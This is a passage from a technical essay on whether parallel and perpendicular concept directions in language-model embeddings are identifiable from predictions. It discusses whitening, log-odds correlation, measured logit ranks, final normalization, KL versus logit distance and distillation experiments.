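The tetrahedron is a small example of a more general objection. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the whitening method from pairs of opposites to categories such as animals. It estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, and reported that the hierarchy of concepts matched a pattern of perpendicular directions.

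*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reran the analysis on concepts that shouldn't show this pattern. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, though one might expect them to point the opposite way. Categories made of random, unrelated objects also showed the pattern, as did real categories in a model with random, untrained unembeddings.

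They explain that if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors perpendicular, and then even invented categories would fit. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their typical cosine is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

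If unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default, then perpendicular directions are much weaker evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. The evidence for parallel offsets is less affected, because the same default makes strong alignment between related pairs more surprising. Park and colleagues did compare their related pairs with random ones.

A model can keep concepts apart without representing them in perpendicular directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector that represents a feature in a hidden layer from the vector that a linear probe uses to read it. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", the probe for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the vector that represents "happy", but the vectors that represent "cat" and "happy" can point in almost the same direction. Garg and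 colleagues prove that this is possible for many features at once, though not if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. A change of basis preserves the dot product of a probe and a representing vector, but can change the angle between two representing vectors.

### A different geometry for every context

By 2026, Park and Veitch's group had moved away from one inner product for all contexts. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, two embeddings are close if they give similar predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small step δ from the embedding f(x), this divergence is approximately ½δᵀCₓδ, where Cₓ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. Each token is now weighted by its predicted probability in context x, so the weights differ from one context to the next.

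The paper uses this geometry to improve steering. A common method trains a linear probe for a concept and adds the probe's vector β to the embedding. A change of basis multiplies embeddings by A and probes by A⁻ᵀ, so this method has different effects in two models with the same predictions. The paper's alternative, dual steering, averages the unembeddings, weighting each token by its predicted probability. It then adds β to this average and finds the embedding that produces the new average. The average is also multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, so the steered predictions are the same in every basis. A very small step of dual steering moves the embedding in the direction Cₓ⁻¹β, the same direction the 2024 method would give with predicted probabilities as the weights.

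The paper proves that, of all the embeddings with a chosen probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions diverge least from the original ones. In one example, the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person forms after the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The common method also gave "to" a lot of probability partway through the shift.

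### Comparing log-odds instead of vectors

We can avoid the choice of basis altogether by comparing what two offsets do to the predictions. Take n contexts, x₁ to xₙ. Let aᵢ be the log-odds of the first pair of tokens in context xᵢ, and bᵢ the log-odds of the second pair. The log-odds correlation is

r = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

This is the cosine similarity of two lists of log-odds. It is an uncentred correlation because we don't subtract the averages first. All distribution-equivalent models give the same value for the same contexts, even if they have different dimensions or large components outside N. In model 2 above, r is 1. Similarly, one remedy that Steck and colleagues suggest is to take cosines between the model's predictions in the original space of users and items, rather than between the learned vectors.

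The correlation is 1 or −1 exactly when the two lists are non-zero multiples of each other. If u and v are the two offsets, this means that for some non-zero β,

f(xᵢ)·(u − βv) = 0 for every sampled context

By the argument for Lemma 8, u and v are then parallel within the part of N that the sampled contexts cover, which is the span of the contexts' embeddings projected onto G. If this span is all of N, u and v are parallel within N, and the log-odds are proportional in every other context too. Checking whether the span is all of N requires some knowledge of the vectors or of the model's effective complexity. If one pair has log-odds of zero in every sampled context, r is undefined.

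Below 1, the value depends on which contexts we sample. The offsets (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) from the start of this section give these results, with embeddings in the original basis:

| Embeddings of the sampled contexts | Log-odds of the first pair | Log-odds of the second pair | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.995 |
| (1, 100) and (1, −100) | 1 and 1 | 11 and −9 | 0.10 |
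| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The first two values match the cosines before and after the stretch. In general, r is the cosine under the inner product uᵀSv, where S is the average of f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the sampled contexts. This equals the ordinary cosine in any basis where S is a multiple of the identity matrix. So the similarity of the two offsets depends on which contexts we sample, and 0.995 and 0.10 are each correct for a different set.

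Researchers therefore need to report which texts they used. They can have the model generate the texts from an empty prompt, stopping at a fixed length. Distribution-equivalent models generate the same texts with the same probabilities, so in a large enough sample they would give the same correlation.

A high r can also be misleading. Suppose two unrelated pairs each consist of a common word and a rare one. If the log-odds for both pairs average 5 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, r is about 25/26, or 0.96, just because one word in each pair is always much more likely than the other. An ordinary correlation, which subtracts the averages, would be about 0. But it can't replace r as a test of parallel offsets, because it would be 1 for log-odds that differ by a constant, which are not proportional. Reporting both measures, alongside their values for random pairs of similar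 frequency, would show how much of the agreement comes from changes in context.

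## How many directions do real language models use?

In published measurements, real language models use nearly all of their directions. For most of the models tested, the effective complexity k is within one or two of the number of dimensions d. If k = d, exactly parallel offsets stay parallel in the whole space in every distribution-equivalent model with the same number of dimensions. The best-known exception is GPT-2 Small, where about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect, which for an exact theorem is very different from having no effect.

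### Why unused directions are unlikely

The embeddings leave a direction n unused only if n·f(x) = 0 in every context x, so a single vector n has to satisfy one exact equation for each context. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, n has 4,096 entries, while the number of possible contexts is practically unlimited. The unembedding offsets leave n unused only if it satisfies a similar equation for each of the other 31,999 tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, call such coincidences very unlikely.

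A small vocabulary can make unused directions unavoidable. Some models read and write bytes instead of words, so they have only about 256 tokens. If a model with 256 tokens has 1,024 dimensions, its unembedding offsets span at most 255 dimensions, and at least 769 directions in embedding space have no effect on the predictions. Parallels between embedding offsets can then disappear, but parallels between unembedding offsets remain if the embeddings span the whole space.

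### The softmax bottleneck

A model with d dimensions can't have an effective complexity above d. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows how this limits language models. A table of the true log-probabilities of English would have a row for each context and a column for each token. If the table's rank is greater than d + 1, no model with d dimensions can match the true probabilities in every context, however powerful the network that computes f(x).

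Nobody can measure the rank of English directly, but Yang and colleagues suspected it was high. If it were low, a few hundred basic patterns could be combined to give every prediction, and the researchers knew of nothing like that in linguistics. Models at the time had a few hundred dimensions and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" tested this on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An ordinary model with 400 dimensions produced a table of log probabilities with rank 400. The paper's alternative averages the probabilities from several softmaxes, so the number of dimensions no longer limits the rank. The rank was 6,467 with three softmaxes and 9,981 with 15, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 58.6 to 56.0. With 20 softmaxes, the rank was no higher and perplexity was slightly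 worse.

If representing English takes more dimensions than a model has, any unused direction is wasted capacity. Training should therefore favor using all of them, though this doesn't prove that trained models do.

### Measured ranks

Carlini and colleagues sent models thousands of random prompts and stacked the resulting logits in a table. The rank of a table is the number of its non-zero singular values. Rounding errors turn zeros into tiny positive numbers, so the researchers looked for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. The rank of a table of logits is either k or k + 1, because subtracting the pivot's logit from each row can lower the rank by at most one.

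| Model | Dimensions | Measured rank (uncertain by 1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The shortfall in GPT-2 Small depended on the precision of the arithmetic. When Carlini and colleagues reran the model with 64-bit numbers, its final hidden vectors used all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen singular values were far smaller than the rest.

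Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, subtracted the average log-probability from each row of their table, so its rank equals k for the sampled contexts. They tested Pythia models with 512 to 1,024 dimensions, using one-token prompts. In each model, the singular values dropped almost to zero immediately after the dth. Adding contexts can raise a table's rank but never lower it, so a sample that reaches rank d shows that k = d, apart from rounding errors.

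The same method works on models whose weights are secret. OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only a few top tokens, but users could recover the rest over many queries by raising the scores of tokens they chose. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 predictions from gpt-3.5-turbo and found a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because model builders usually choose powers of two. Each corrupted prediction can add one to the rank, so about 500 of them would explain the difference.

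### Low rank over longer stretches of text

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* reports that language models are approximately low-rank. This isn't evidence for unused directions, because the paper studies a larger table. Each row is a text so far, such as "The film was". Each column combines a possible continuation, such as "not very", with a token that could come after it, such as "good". Each entry is the token's logit after the text and the continuation, minus the average logit there. The columns with an empty continuation form the ordinary table, so the full larger table has a rank of at least k.

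The researchers built a table from up to 10,000 texts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. For the model OLMo-7b, the table's singular values followed a power law, with the ith roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. When the exponent is above 0.5, the number of directions needed for a given accuracy stops growing as the table gets larger, whereas below 0.5 it keeps growing in proportion to the table. The exponent was only about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b, so the structure seems to come from training.

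The number of directions can stop growing and still be enormous. If an arbitrarily large table followed the power law for OLMo-7b exactly, about 8,600 directions would account for half the sum of its squared entries, and about 40 trillion would account for 90%. A power law never reaches zero, so this result is not evidence of unused directions. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies an idealized model in which the larger table's rank never exceeds a fixed number, but real models have this property only approximately.

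### Directions that barely matter

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found about a dozen weak directions in GPT-2 Small's output matrix, and Carlini and colleagues found about a dozen in its embeddings. Which of the two contains the small numbers depends partly on how we treat the learned scales of the final normalization. We can count them as part of the embeddings or, as *Confidence Regulation Neurons* does, multiply them into the output matrix.

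Moving the scales is a change of basis, and it can change the singular values of both matrices. Whitening makes all the singular values of the centred unembeddings equal, so a small singular value in the output matrix doesn't by itself show that a direction matters little. The rank is the same in every basis. For a given set of contexts and a given pivot, the singular values of the log-odds table don't change either, because the table contains only predictions.

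Training choices can affect how many weak directions a model has. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* compares two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The version trained with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was largest among the ten or so smallest. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store information redundantly, making its output directions more dependent on one another.

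Llama 2 13B has a smoother spectrum. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found one large singular value in the model's output matrix, for a direction that closely tracks how common each token is. The other singular values form a long tail that declines only at the very end. Cancedda called the weakest 5% of the model's 5,120 directions, or 256 of them, "dark".

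These directions are important in the middle of the network. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it can direct its attention to the first token, which acts as a sink. Early layers mark this token with a large vector that lies almost entirely in the dark directions, and the last few layers erase the mark before the model makes its prediction at that position.

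A direction can be nearly useless to the output matrix and still be essential to the network. Removing dark signals after an early layer could make the model write fragments such as "the E, the S, the E". But when Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed other directions, a quarter of the total, after layer 12, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

### What final normalization changes

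Some models end with LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. The coordinates then always add up to zero, which removes one dimension. LayerNorm next divides the coordinates by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned scale, and adds a learned bias.

For example, suppose the centred vector is (2, −1, −1) and there are no learned scales or bias. Adding 5 to every coordinate of a token's unembedding changes its logit by 5 × (2 − 1 − 1) = 0. Centred coordinates sum to zero in every context, so the direction (1, 1, 1) is exactly unused. Adding a different multiple of it to each token's unembedding could make parallel offsets non-parallel without changing any prediction.

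The learned bias usually restores the missing dimension, because it adds a fixed vector to every embedding. Carlini and colleagues found this bias in every LayerNorm model they surveyed. However, the bias cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another, so the differences between embeddings still span at most d − 1 dimensions. The older version of the diversity condition concerns these differences, so it fails for every LayerNorm model, but the newer version from Marconato and colleagues can still hold.

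If we treat the bias's effect as a separate term for each token, the remaining vectors again leave one direction exactly unused. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* centres the weights that read from a normalized vector, which removes the part of them that LayerNorm makes irrelevant. Without this step, cosine similarities between rows of the output matrix could partly reflect numbers that the model never uses.

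Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average and so doesn't lose a dimension. It gives every vector the same length, which places the vectors on a sphere that the learned scales then stretch into an ellipsoid. Restricting the vectors to this surface doesn't reduce their rank. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but its points span the plane. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) distinguishes the dimension of the surface that hidden vectors lie on from the dimension of their span, which can be larger. Our theorems about parallel offsets depend on the span.

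The ellipsoid contains information that these theorems don't use. The same paper explains that fitting it to a model's logits can determine the output matrix up to a rotation or reflection, instead of up to any invertible matrix. So among models with this kind of normalization, if the contexts are varied enough, the predictions determine the angles between unembedding offsets once we multiply the learned scales into the output matrix. A model without the normalization could make the same predictions with different angles. The fit is also demanding, since a general ellipsoid centred at the origin has about 8.4 million coefficients in 4,096 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for this stronger recovery.

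Weak directions also affect the predictions indirectly, through normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* measured this by fixing neurons at their average activation, with and without holding the normalization scale constant. For neurons that write mostly to weak directions, about 80% of the effect on the loss came through normalization in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

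One such neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to limit overconfidence. When a passage repeats, the model assigns a very high probability to one next token, and the neuron becomes more active. Preventing this increase in activity reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron's direct effect on the logits is very small, so measuring only that would understate its influence.

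### Reading the theorem when singular values are small

The exact theorem depends only on whether a direction affects the predictions, not on how much. Identical predictions determine the vectors' components, up to a change of basis, along every direction that has an effect, however small, but don't constrain the components along directions that have none.

The earlier four-token example shows that this distinction can matter little in practice. Its embeddings lay on the floor, so the unembeddings could have any height without changing the model's output. Suppose the embeddings now move slightly off the floor, to (a, b, 0.001c), where a, b and c vary independently between −1 and 1. The table compares this model with the same model in another basis, and with a model whose unembeddings have zero height.

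| | Original | New basis | Heights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (a, b, 0.001c) | (a, b, c) | (a, b, 0.001c) |
| Offset from "easy" to "easiest" | (1, 2, 5) | (1, 2, 0.005) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" | (2, 4, −3) | (2, 4, −0.003) | (2, 4, 0) |
| Cosine similarity of the offsets | −0.17 | 0.999996 | 1 |
| Log-odds when a = b = c = 1 | 3.005 and 5.997 | 3.005 and 5.997 | 3 and 6 |
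| Effective complexity | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The original model meets the diversity condition, so its two offsets are not parallel in any model with exactly the same predictions. The model without heights has parallel offsets, which the theorem allows because its predictions are slightly different. But the log-odds of these pairs never differ by more than 0.005, which changes the ratio of two probabilities by about half a percent. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 3.005 and 5.997 round to 3 and 6, so the difference would disappear.

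For most purposes, it would be reasonable to call these offsets parallel and ignore the cosine of −0.17. The theorem alone doesn't justify this. We also have to decide how large a change in log-odds we are willing to ignore, and check that removing the weak direction causes a smaller change than that in the contexts we care about.

We can't determine this from the size of the embeddings along the direction alone. If the height of the first offset were 2,000 instead of 5, removing it would change the log-odds by up to 2, and the ratio of the probabilities by a factor of up to 7.4. A small singular value in the output matrix isn't enough either, because the embeddings may be large along that direction. In Xu's experiments, weak output directions often had large effects on likely tokens, so we shouldn't judge directions by the output matrix alone.

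Two models' predictions must match very closely to determine a component along a weak direction. Suppose a second model has the same embeddings as the original and differs only in the height of the first offset. If the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" agree to within 0.005 in every context, that height could be anywhere from 0 to 10, while agreement to within 0.0001 restricts it to between 4.9 and 5.1. The similarity bound that Nielsen and colleagues prove for nearly equal models likewise gets weaker as the smallest relevant variance in the logits shrinks.

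## What if two models' predictions are only nearly the same?

Separately trained language models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the exact theorems don't apply to real pairs of models. Whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly matching vectors depends on how we measure closeness. Two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common measure, while two offsets are parallel in one model and perpendicular in the other. But if all the logits are close, including those of very unlikely tokens, then log-odds that are proportional in one model are nearly proportional in the other.

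### Kullback–Leibler divergence

For two models p and q and one context x, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens y. It compares the two probabilities of each token on a logarithmic scale and weights the result by how often p would produce that token. To compare whole models, we average over contexts. Swapping p and q usually changes the result.

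A language model is trained to lower its loss, which is the average negative log of the probability it gives to the actual next token. If p had generated the text, q's loss would exceed p's by exactly the KL divergence.

Because of the weighting, rare tokens add little to the divergence. Suppose p gives "lucky" a probability of one in a million after some text, q gives it one in a billion, and the models otherwise agree. The log-odds of "lucky" over any other token differ by 6.9, but the divergence is only about 0.000006.

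A small divergence limits the log-probabilities of likely tokens more than those of rare ones. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence in a context is 0.0002, no token's probability differs by more than 0.01 between the models. A token with a probability of 0.2 must stay between 0.19 and 0.21, so its logarithm can change by only about 0.05, but a token with a probability of 0.00001 could become a billion times less likely. Parallel offsets require proportional log-odds in every context, and words like "easiest" and "luckiest" are rare in most contexts, so a small divergence does little to keep their log-odds proportional.

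### A small divergence with different parallels

Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small divergence guarantees very little about a model's vectors. They start with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length, ρ, and in which each embedding points closest to the unembedding of one favoured token. To make the second model, they shuffle the unembeddings among the tokens, then move each embedding, keeping its length the same and giving it the same angle to its favoured token's new unembedding as it had to the old one.

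As ρ grows, both models assign almost all probability to the same token in every context, so the divergence shrinks to zero. The embeddings do not change, and for a suitable shuffle no matrix converts one model's embeddings into the other's. The construction works in any space of two or more dimensions, provided there are more tokens than dimensions.

The theorem is about embeddings, but the same construction can also make parallel unembedding offsets no longer parallel. The following example, which is not from the paper, has four tokens and four contexts. Each context has an embedding of length 1 that points towards its favoured token.

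| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g("easy") | (ρ, 0) | (ρ, 0) |
| g("easiest") | (0, ρ) | (−ρ, 0) |
| g("lucky") | (0, −ρ) | (0, −ρ) |
| g("luckiest") | (−ρ, 0) | (0, ρ) |
| Offset from "easy" to "easiest" | (−ρ, ρ) | (−2ρ, 0) |
| Offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" | (−ρ, ρ) | (0, 2ρ) |

The offsets are equal in model 1 and perpendicular in model 2. Both models meet the diversity condition, so unused directions can't explain the difference. No change of basis can repair it either, because the log-odds correlation between the two pairs, taken over the four contexts, is 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. That is true for every ρ, while the divergence collapses:

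| ρ | Probability of the favoured token | KL divergence | Logit distance (defined below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 | 0.00000004 | 28 |

In the context that favours "easy", with ρ = 10, "lucky" is about 22,000 times as likely as "luckiest" in model 1 and equally likely in model 2. But both models give the two words a combined probability of less than 0.01%, so the disagreement adds almost nothing to the divergence.

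Nielsen and colleagues simulated their own version with ρ between 3 and 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured similarity with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map converts one set of vectors into the other and near 0 if the sets have no linear relation. This correlation never rose above 0.001.

A corollary shows that if every input in a dataset has exactly one correct answer, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss even when no linear map connects their embeddings. Most contexts in ordinary text have several plausible next words, so they don't meet this condition. But most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary still have negligible probability in any given context, which lets the embeddings differ in this way while the predictions stay nearly the same. The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show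 that training produces them.

The paper's evidence from trained models comes from image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This pair shows that two about equally good models can have different vectors, but their predictions also differed a lot, with a divergence of about 1.13.

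### Counting rare tokens equally

The same paper defines a distance that does control the vectors. Choose a pivot token y₀. For each other token y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, across contexts, of the log-odds of y over y₀ in the first model, and s′(y) the same for the second. Then take the standard deviation across contexts of

log p(y|x) / s(y) − log p′(y|x) / s′(y)

and of the same expression with y₀ in place of y in the two logarithms. The largest value over all the tokens compared is the first of four terms. Another term does the same with tokens and contexts swapped, and two more compare the scaling factors directly, with a very small weight (0.00001 in the experiments). The log-likelihood variance distance is the largest of the four. A rare token can raise it as much as a common one, and in the simulation above it stayed at about 1.32 while the divergence vanished.

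Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two models' vectors is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. Their dissimilarity measure runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and would be about 0.00012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2.

The paper has no theorem about parallel offsets, but we can derive one from the definition of the distance. Suppose the distance is at most ε whether the pivot is "easy" or "lucky". If we scale the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" to a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two models' values has a standard deviation of at most 2ε, by the triangle inequality. The same holds for "luckiest" over "lucky", so the ordinary correlation between the two pairs' log-odds can change by at most 4ε from one model to the other.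 A bound on the log-odds correlation would tell us more about parallel offsets, because ordinary correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to either pair's log-odds.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained small networks to sort points in a plane by their angle, with 20 random starts for each width from 16 to 256 neurons. They kept the networks with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks were closer to each other by the new distance, with less variation between runs, and their vectors were more similar. Smaller distances went with more similar vectors even where the bound was too weak to guarantee it, which suggests that a tighter theorem may be possible.

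### The logit distance

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues replaced this with a simpler distance. Centre the unembeddings so that each model's logits add up to zero in every context. The logit distance, D, is then given by

D² = average over contexts of Σ (ℓ(y) − ℓ′(y))²

where ℓ(y) and ℓ′(y) are the two models' logits for token y and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Every token has the same weight, however improbable it is.

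A small logit distance forces a small divergence, because D² is always at least twice the KL divergence. The reverse holds only if no probability in either model falls below some τ, which must be less than 1/3:

D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/32,000, so the multiplier is at least about 14 million. Real models give many tokens far smaller probabilities. The paper also shows that the factor 1/τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic terms, so the bound is weak because of KL divergence itself, not because of the proof.

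The logit distance has a direct consequence for parallel offsets, though the paper doesn't state it. Suppose that in the first model the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" are always β times those of "luckiest" over "lucky". Let a′ and b′ be the same two log-odds in the second model. The mismatch a′ − βb′ depends only on how much four logits differ between the models, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

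root-mean-square of (a′ − βb′) ≤ √(2 + 2β²) × D

With β = 1 and D = 0.15, the mismatch is at most 0.3, so if a′ has a root-mean-square size of 3, the log-odds correlation of the two pairs in the second model is at least 0.995. The argument doesn't need the diversity condition or models of the same dimension. It guarantees nearly proportional log-odds but not a high cosine similarity, which still depends on the basis.

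D is hard to keep small when the vocabulary is large. If each of 32,000 logits is off by just 0.01, D is about 1.8. But only four logits matter for any one parallel, so it makes more sense to compare those directly.

### The bounds on similarity

Nielsen and colleagues prove two bounds on the vectors themselves. For the first, let μ be the variance of the logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they can vary. Then

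mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

and this applies to both embeddings and unembeddings. In the example with 32,000 logits each off by 0.01, D² is 3.2. With 4,096 dimensions, μ would have to be at least 0.0078 to guarantee a correlation of 0.9. As with small singular values, a direction that barely affects the logits weakens the guarantee.

A perfect canonical correlation for both sets of vectors still doesn't imply equal predictions, because the two linear maps might not fit together. The second bound therefore uses a measure that is zero only for linearly equivalent models. As in the proof of linear equivalence, d tokens and a pivot determine a matrix that should convert one model's embeddings into the other's. The measure is the root-mean-square error of this conversion over every context and every choice of tokens, and it is at most

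√(2d / (k − 1)) × D / σ

Here k is the size of the vocabulary, and σ is the smallest singular value of any matrix whose columns are d offsets from a common pivot. For Llama 2's values of k and d, the square root is about 0.51, so the result depends mainly on σ.

The bound assumes that every such matrix is invertible, which is false when there are exact parallels. If the offset from "easy" to "easiest" is a multiple of the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest", the four unembeddings lie in one plane. With "easy" as the pivot, the offsets to the other three words are then linearly dependent, so in three or more dimensions any matrix containing all three has no inverse. If the parallel is only approximate, σ is tiny and the bound is weak. The second bound is therefore least useful for models with the parallels we care about, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The first bound and the inequality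 for a′ − βb′ don't have this problem.

### Students that copy predictions but not vectors

The experiments in the 2026 paper use distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's predictions. The researchers compared the usual method, minimizing KL divergence, with minimizing the absolute or squared differences between logits. They used three datasets: synthetic points with 7 labels, CIFAR-100 photographs, and generated images of birds. The bird images had labels for 33 species and 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour. The students learned only from the teacher's species predictions, and the researchers then tested whether a linear probe could read the attributes from the students' embeddings.

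| Data | Measure | KL | Absolute logit error | Squared logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Label accuracy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | Canonical correlation with teacher | 0.580 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Label accuracy | 0.480 | 0.492 | 0.493 |
| CIFAR-100 | Canonical correlation with teacher | 0.515 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Birds | Label accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Canonical correlation with teacher | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
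| Birds | Attribute accuracy | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The KL students named bird species slightly more accurately than the teacher, whose accuracy was 0.91, but their embeddings had lost nearly all the linear information about the birds' attributes. The teacher scored 0.92 on attributes, where guessing would score about 0.03.

These results don't isolate the effect of the distance as cleanly as the theory does. On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained on logits also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. Some of the gap may therefore exist because KL training fit the teacher less well, not only because it gives little weight to unlikely labels.

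Nielsen and colleagues warn that distillation with KL divergence may also lose parallel vectors, but they didn't test for parallel vectors, and none of their experiments used language models. They also note that if a teacher's logits for unlikely tokens are mostly noise, a student trained to match every logit will learn the noise.

### Hidden layers

These results all concern the vectors at the very end of the network. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proves a result for earlier layers, but there "nearly" refers to the hidden vectors instead of the predictions. The models in its theorem are perfectly trained on unlimited data, and their hidden vectors match only approximately.

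Split a network into an early part, which computes a hidden vector, and a late part, which turns that vector into the output. Suppose that every perfectly trained version gives the same outputs, and that the late part never stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. Then for any two versions, some combination of rotation, reflection and translation brings each hidden vector of one to within

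ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

of the matching vector in the other. Δ is the largest distance between two hidden vectors, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

We can see why by following a hidden vector of the first model through its late part to the output, and then running the second model's late part backwards. This gives the second model's hidden vector for the same input. Neither step distorts distances much, and by an older theorem in geometry, any map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly.

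A rotation preserves both parallels and cosines, so we could learn more about offsets from a small ε than from the final-layer theorems. This conclusion isn't in the paper, but it is easy to work out. Each end of an offset can be off by up to ε, so the offset can be off by up to 2ε. If two offsets are each 40 times as long as ε, each can turn by at most about 3 degrees, and the angle between them can change by at most about 6 degrees.

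This result is hard to use because the constant c is large. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, and its formula never gives a smaller value in higher dimensions. If the late part distorts distances by just 1%, ε is about 2.7Δ. That bound is uninformative, because sliding one set of vectors over the other already brings every pair to within about 2Δ.

The other assumptions also fit language models poorly. The late part has to be smooth and invertible, but a final normalization discards the length of the hidden vector. The hidden vectors have to fill a convex region, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. But a model with a limited context length has only finitely many contexts, so its hidden vectors are isolated points.

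The paper's application of the theorem to language models also has a gap. The theorem requires perfectly trained models to have identical outputs. The paper takes the output to be the final embedding f(x), which predictions determine only up to a linear map. Suppose the late part does nothing, so that the hidden vector is f(x) and L = 0. The theorem would then imply that the hidden vectors of any two versions match exactly after a rotation, reflection and translation. But a change of basis can stretch f(x) a hundredfold in one direction without changing any prediction. Using log-odds as the output would close the gap, since they are the same in both models. The limit on stretching would then apply to the map from hidden vectors to log-odds.

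The paper tests the mechanism on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the researchers made the late part distort distances less, the hidden vectors of separately trained networks matched more closely. They also compared two training runs of the language model Pythia-160M. The average error was 13% of the largest distance between vectors after the best linear map, and 15% after the best rotation and rescaling. Most offsets are shorter than that largest distance, so an error that size could easily hide whether two of them are parallel, although the paper calls the linear alignment excellent.

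### When no model can match the text

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles to bringing models so close together through better training that their remaining differences don't matter. Real models have limited dimension, and the softmax can't output zero.

If a model has too few dimensions to represent the true distribution of text, several approximations to it may be equally good. For example, the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2. The tables with rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and with rows (0, 0), (0, 1) both approximate it with a total squared error of 1, the lowest possible for a table of rank 1. Language models don't minimize squared error, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that two perfectly trained models could use their limited dimensions to represent different patterns. A parallel might then appear in one model and not in the other.

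*Statistical and structural identifiability* argues that the best approximation is unique even when the model can't match the true distribution. But the argument assumes the unembeddings are fixed and only the embedding for each context is optimized. In training, both can change, like the two factors in the table.

The softmax creates a different problem. Suppose that "Once upon a" is always followed by "time", and that the model has only one other candidate for the next word. If the log-odds of "time" are 10, the loss in this context is about 0.000045, and raising them to 20 reduces it to about 0.000000002. Higher log-odds always reduce the loss, so there is no best model for two training runs to converge to. The text doesn't determine the finite value at which training stops.

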